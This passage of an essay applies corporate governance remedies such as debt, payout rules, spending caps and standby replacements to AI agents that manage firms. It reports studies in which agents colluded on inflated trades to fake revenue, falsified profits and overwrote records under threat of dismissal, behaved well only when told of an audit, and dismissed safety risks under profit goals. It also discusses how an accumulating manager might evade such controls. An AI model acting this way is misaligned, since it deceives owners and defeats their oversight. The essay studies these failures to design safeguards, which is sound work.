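Owners who cannot tell what the manager wants can still limit how much it can keep. Jensen's remedy was debt, provided the firm does not keep the money it borrows. If a firm borrows $750 million, its manager has that much more to spend, unless the firm uses the money to buy back shares, in which case the manager has no more than before and must pay interest out of future earnings. The share-price evidence fits this distinction. Jensen reported that prices rose by an average of 21.9% over two days when firms exchanged debt for common stock, but tended to fall when firms sold debt for cash. He thought tax explained some of these results but not all.

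Debt can also make a manager easier to replace. Jensen described strip financing, in which each investor holds about the same proportion of all the firm's riskier securities. If the firm misses a payment on one of these, the investors gain new rights, such as seats on the board, and can quickly replace the managers. They also have little reason to fight over who gets paid first, so they can reorganize the firm without going through bankruptcy.

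A manager can behave this way without valuing money for its own sake. If the firm defaulted, the vaccine agent could lose control of it, and so lose the chance to fund more research. The agent valued future control at $500 million in the earlier example, so it would rather pay $60 million in interest than keep the money and lose control, even if the lenders would give nothing to malaria research.

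The threat is weaker against an agent that expects to lose its position soon anyway. Debt also gives an accumulator an acceptable reason to hoard, since a heavily indebted firm needs a reserve. The owners could limit the reserve, but they would have to decide how much was enough.

The firm's worst years limit how much debt it can safely carry. Suppose it has $100 million of free cash flow before interest in a normal year and $60 million in a bad one. At 8% interest, a debt of $750 million costs $60 million a year, which still leaves the manager $40 million to spend in every normal year. More debt would reduce this amount, but it would also put the firm at risk of default in a bad year, which would hurt the owners whatever the manager's goal was.

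### Which other remedies carry over?

Firms usually give human managers a reason to care about the share price. For example, in the leveraged buyouts Jensen described, where investors bought a firm mostly with borrowed money, top managers often received 15 to 20% of the shares.

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives such as bonuses and fines may not work on AI agents, because an agent may not care about money. Developers might be able to make it care, but that could backfire. An agent that wanted money for itself would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they are not good enough at a task, which incentives do not fix.

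Instrumental convergence suggests that pay might affect an AI manager more than this implies. The vaccine agent doesn't want to be rich, but it would work for shares if it could sell them and spend the money on research. But the owners would then be giving it the resources they wanted to keep from it.

A minimum payout rule applies whatever the manager wants. The owners might require the firm to distribute 60% of its earnings each year, under a rule like the one for American private foundations. This would sometimes force a faithful manager to pay out money that the firm needed, so the owners, but not the manager, should be able to suspend the rule.

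A spending cap limits what the manager can commit without approval. It makes large diversions harder but doesn't stop cash from piling up, so it works best with a minimum payout. Owners should count related purchases together, because a manager could split a $10 million contract into ten contracts of $1 million to stay under the cap.

Owners can also keep a replacement ready. If another system can read the firm's records and take over within a week, owners can credibly threaten to dismiss the current one. Kolt points out that terminating an AI agent in a high-stakes role may be costly, and that some agents may resist. Both problems are easier to handle before the firm depends on one system.

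| Remedy | Does it depend on what the manager wants? | How an accumulator might get around it | Main cost if the manager is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares or bonuses | Yes, it must have a use for money | Spend the pay on its own goal | The pay itself |
| Debt, with the proceeds paid out | Partly, it must value control of the firm | Keep a large reserve "against default" | A greater risk of bankruptcy |
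| Minimum payout | No | Report lower earnings | The firm may pay out money it needs |
| Spending cap | No | Split up large purchases | Delays to good projects |
| A replacement kept ready | Partly, it must value its position | Hide bad results, or make the handover difficult | The cost of the standby system |

A minimum payout and a spending cap together seem the best starting point, because neither requires the owners to know the manager's goal. But a rule that the firm must pay out 60% of its earnings is only as reliable as the earnings figure, which an AI system may calculate.

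### Can owners trust accounts that an AI prepares?

Some models will inflate a firm's results if its owners set the wrong target. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of six firms in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents only had to earn as much as they could. They then told the agents running two rival roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue in 30 days or lose their position.

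GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed that the two firms sell each other coffee at far above the market price. When a second copy of the model ran the rival, they traded this way in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at about 60 times the market price and recorded $30,000 of revenue. As the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro also took part in all three of its runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

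The buyers in that run had 90 days to pay, so the revenue brought in no cash by the deadline. Owners should therefore compare the sales a firm reports with the money it has collected. Accounting rules can also help. With a profit target instead of a revenue target, the two copies of Astra again traded in every run when each could keep the goods on its books at the inflated price. When the simulation valued the goods at market prices at the end, they traded in only one run of three.

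Warning the agents about an audit worked even better. When the researchers added one sentence saying that an outside auditor would review every transaction, the inflated trades under the revenue target disappeared. The agents still pursued the target, but by selling real coffee at a loss. The end of the inflated trades is encouraging, though it comes from only three runs. It is also a reason for caution about announced tests, since an agent may behave well only when it expects someone to check.

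The threat of replacement can make accounts less reliable. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, had four models report a company's results for five years. They told the models that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, and that they might not be fully monitored. Every report was accurate in the first two years, when the company made a profit. In the three years of losses, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and 14 of 20 runs, and they often overwrote the original data too. These models are now old, and each made only five runs. Still, owners who rely on the threat of replacement to keep a manager honest should make sure it cannot edit the only copy of the records.

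*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no sign that trading agents misled others more when their revenue was falling. But its estimate was consistent with the odds of misleading others falling by almost three-quarters or more than doubling, so it is only weak evidence against the other two studies.

Accounts may also be wrong because the system made a mistake. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the graders' criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. At this level of skill, an error in the books is weak evidence of dishonesty, though newer models may do better.

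In the financial spreadsheet tasks of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), 85% of the leading agents' failed attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgment, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Owners would find a bad assumption harder to spot than a sum that does not add up, but they could check whether the errors mostly understate the firm's earnings. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate earnings and sometimes understate them, while a manager that wanted to retain cash despite a minimum payout rule would tend to understate them.

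Owners can easily check some of an AI's reports against the underlying records. *KiranaBench* (2026), a simulation of a neighbourhood shop with AI staff, compared the sales that the AI cashier reported with the true total in the register. Two models were exactly right every day, while the other two were wrong on 6% and 27% of days. *FinBalance* (2026) ran models' accounting entries through a ledger and compared the result with the balance sheets the models had reported. When the models were given the differences and could revise their work, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

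Owners can use a ledger to detect books that contradict themselves, but they need evidence from outside the firm to detect books that are consistently false. The bank can report the cash balance directly to them, and customers can confirm what they owe.

### Who checks, and what never reaches the accounts

An AI-run firm may make more transactions than people can review. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that they can fail in the same ways and that people might trust them too much. Wang (2026) tested one such failure in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* Models in the role of an auditor estimated a figure in a client's accounts, and then someone told them it was too high or too low without offering new evidence.

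Most of the models kept their judgments when the client's finance chief objected, but changed them when the objection came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the same rank, or even a reviewer from another firm. An AI manager trying to influence an AI auditor might therefore have more success going through someone the auditor regarded as a colleague. Wang recommends that such systems revise a judgment only for new evidence, and that organizations decide deliberately who may challenge the systems.

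A manager's accounts can also be accurate but omit something the owners would want to know. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, studied this with eight models in 3,600 trials. Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read one of three documents. One described a rise in workplace accidents from one to two to four over three quarters, another described near misses concentrated on one shift, and the third described a product whose irritation score lay on the border between two hazard categories. In every document, an expert at the company offered a reassuring interpretation.

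The instructions came in three versions. The first gave no objective. The second made maximizing profitability the primary objective and told the model not to escalate routine matters or miss serious ones. The third also described the consequences of both mistakes. A panel of three models then judged whether each response had accepted the expert's reassurance.

| Instructions | Change in the share of responses that dismissed the risk | Share that recommended telling the board |
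|---|---|---|
| No objective | (baseline) | 74.4% |
| Maximize profitability | +6.8 percentage points | 60.5% |
| The same, with the costs of both mistakes | +5.4 percentage points | 66.0% |

The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their reasoning, but with the profit objective they more often dismissed them on financial grounds. In a further experiment without the warning about routine matters, a profit objective still raised dismissals by 8.3 points, while a safety objective made almost no difference.

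The averages combine very different results. With the profit objective, dismissals rose by more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no effect. The warnings were deliberately ambiguous, so we can't tell whether the models were right to send three-quarters of them to the board. When danger was obvious, every model reported it, whatever its instructions.

This creates a problem for owners who want their cash back. In the earlier comparison, the mandate to maximize the value of payouts limited accumulation best, but it is also a financial objective. That wording was not among those So tested, but objectives such as growth and efficiency had effects similar to that of profit. It might therefore help to give the same documents to a second system that has no profit objective and reports directly to the board.
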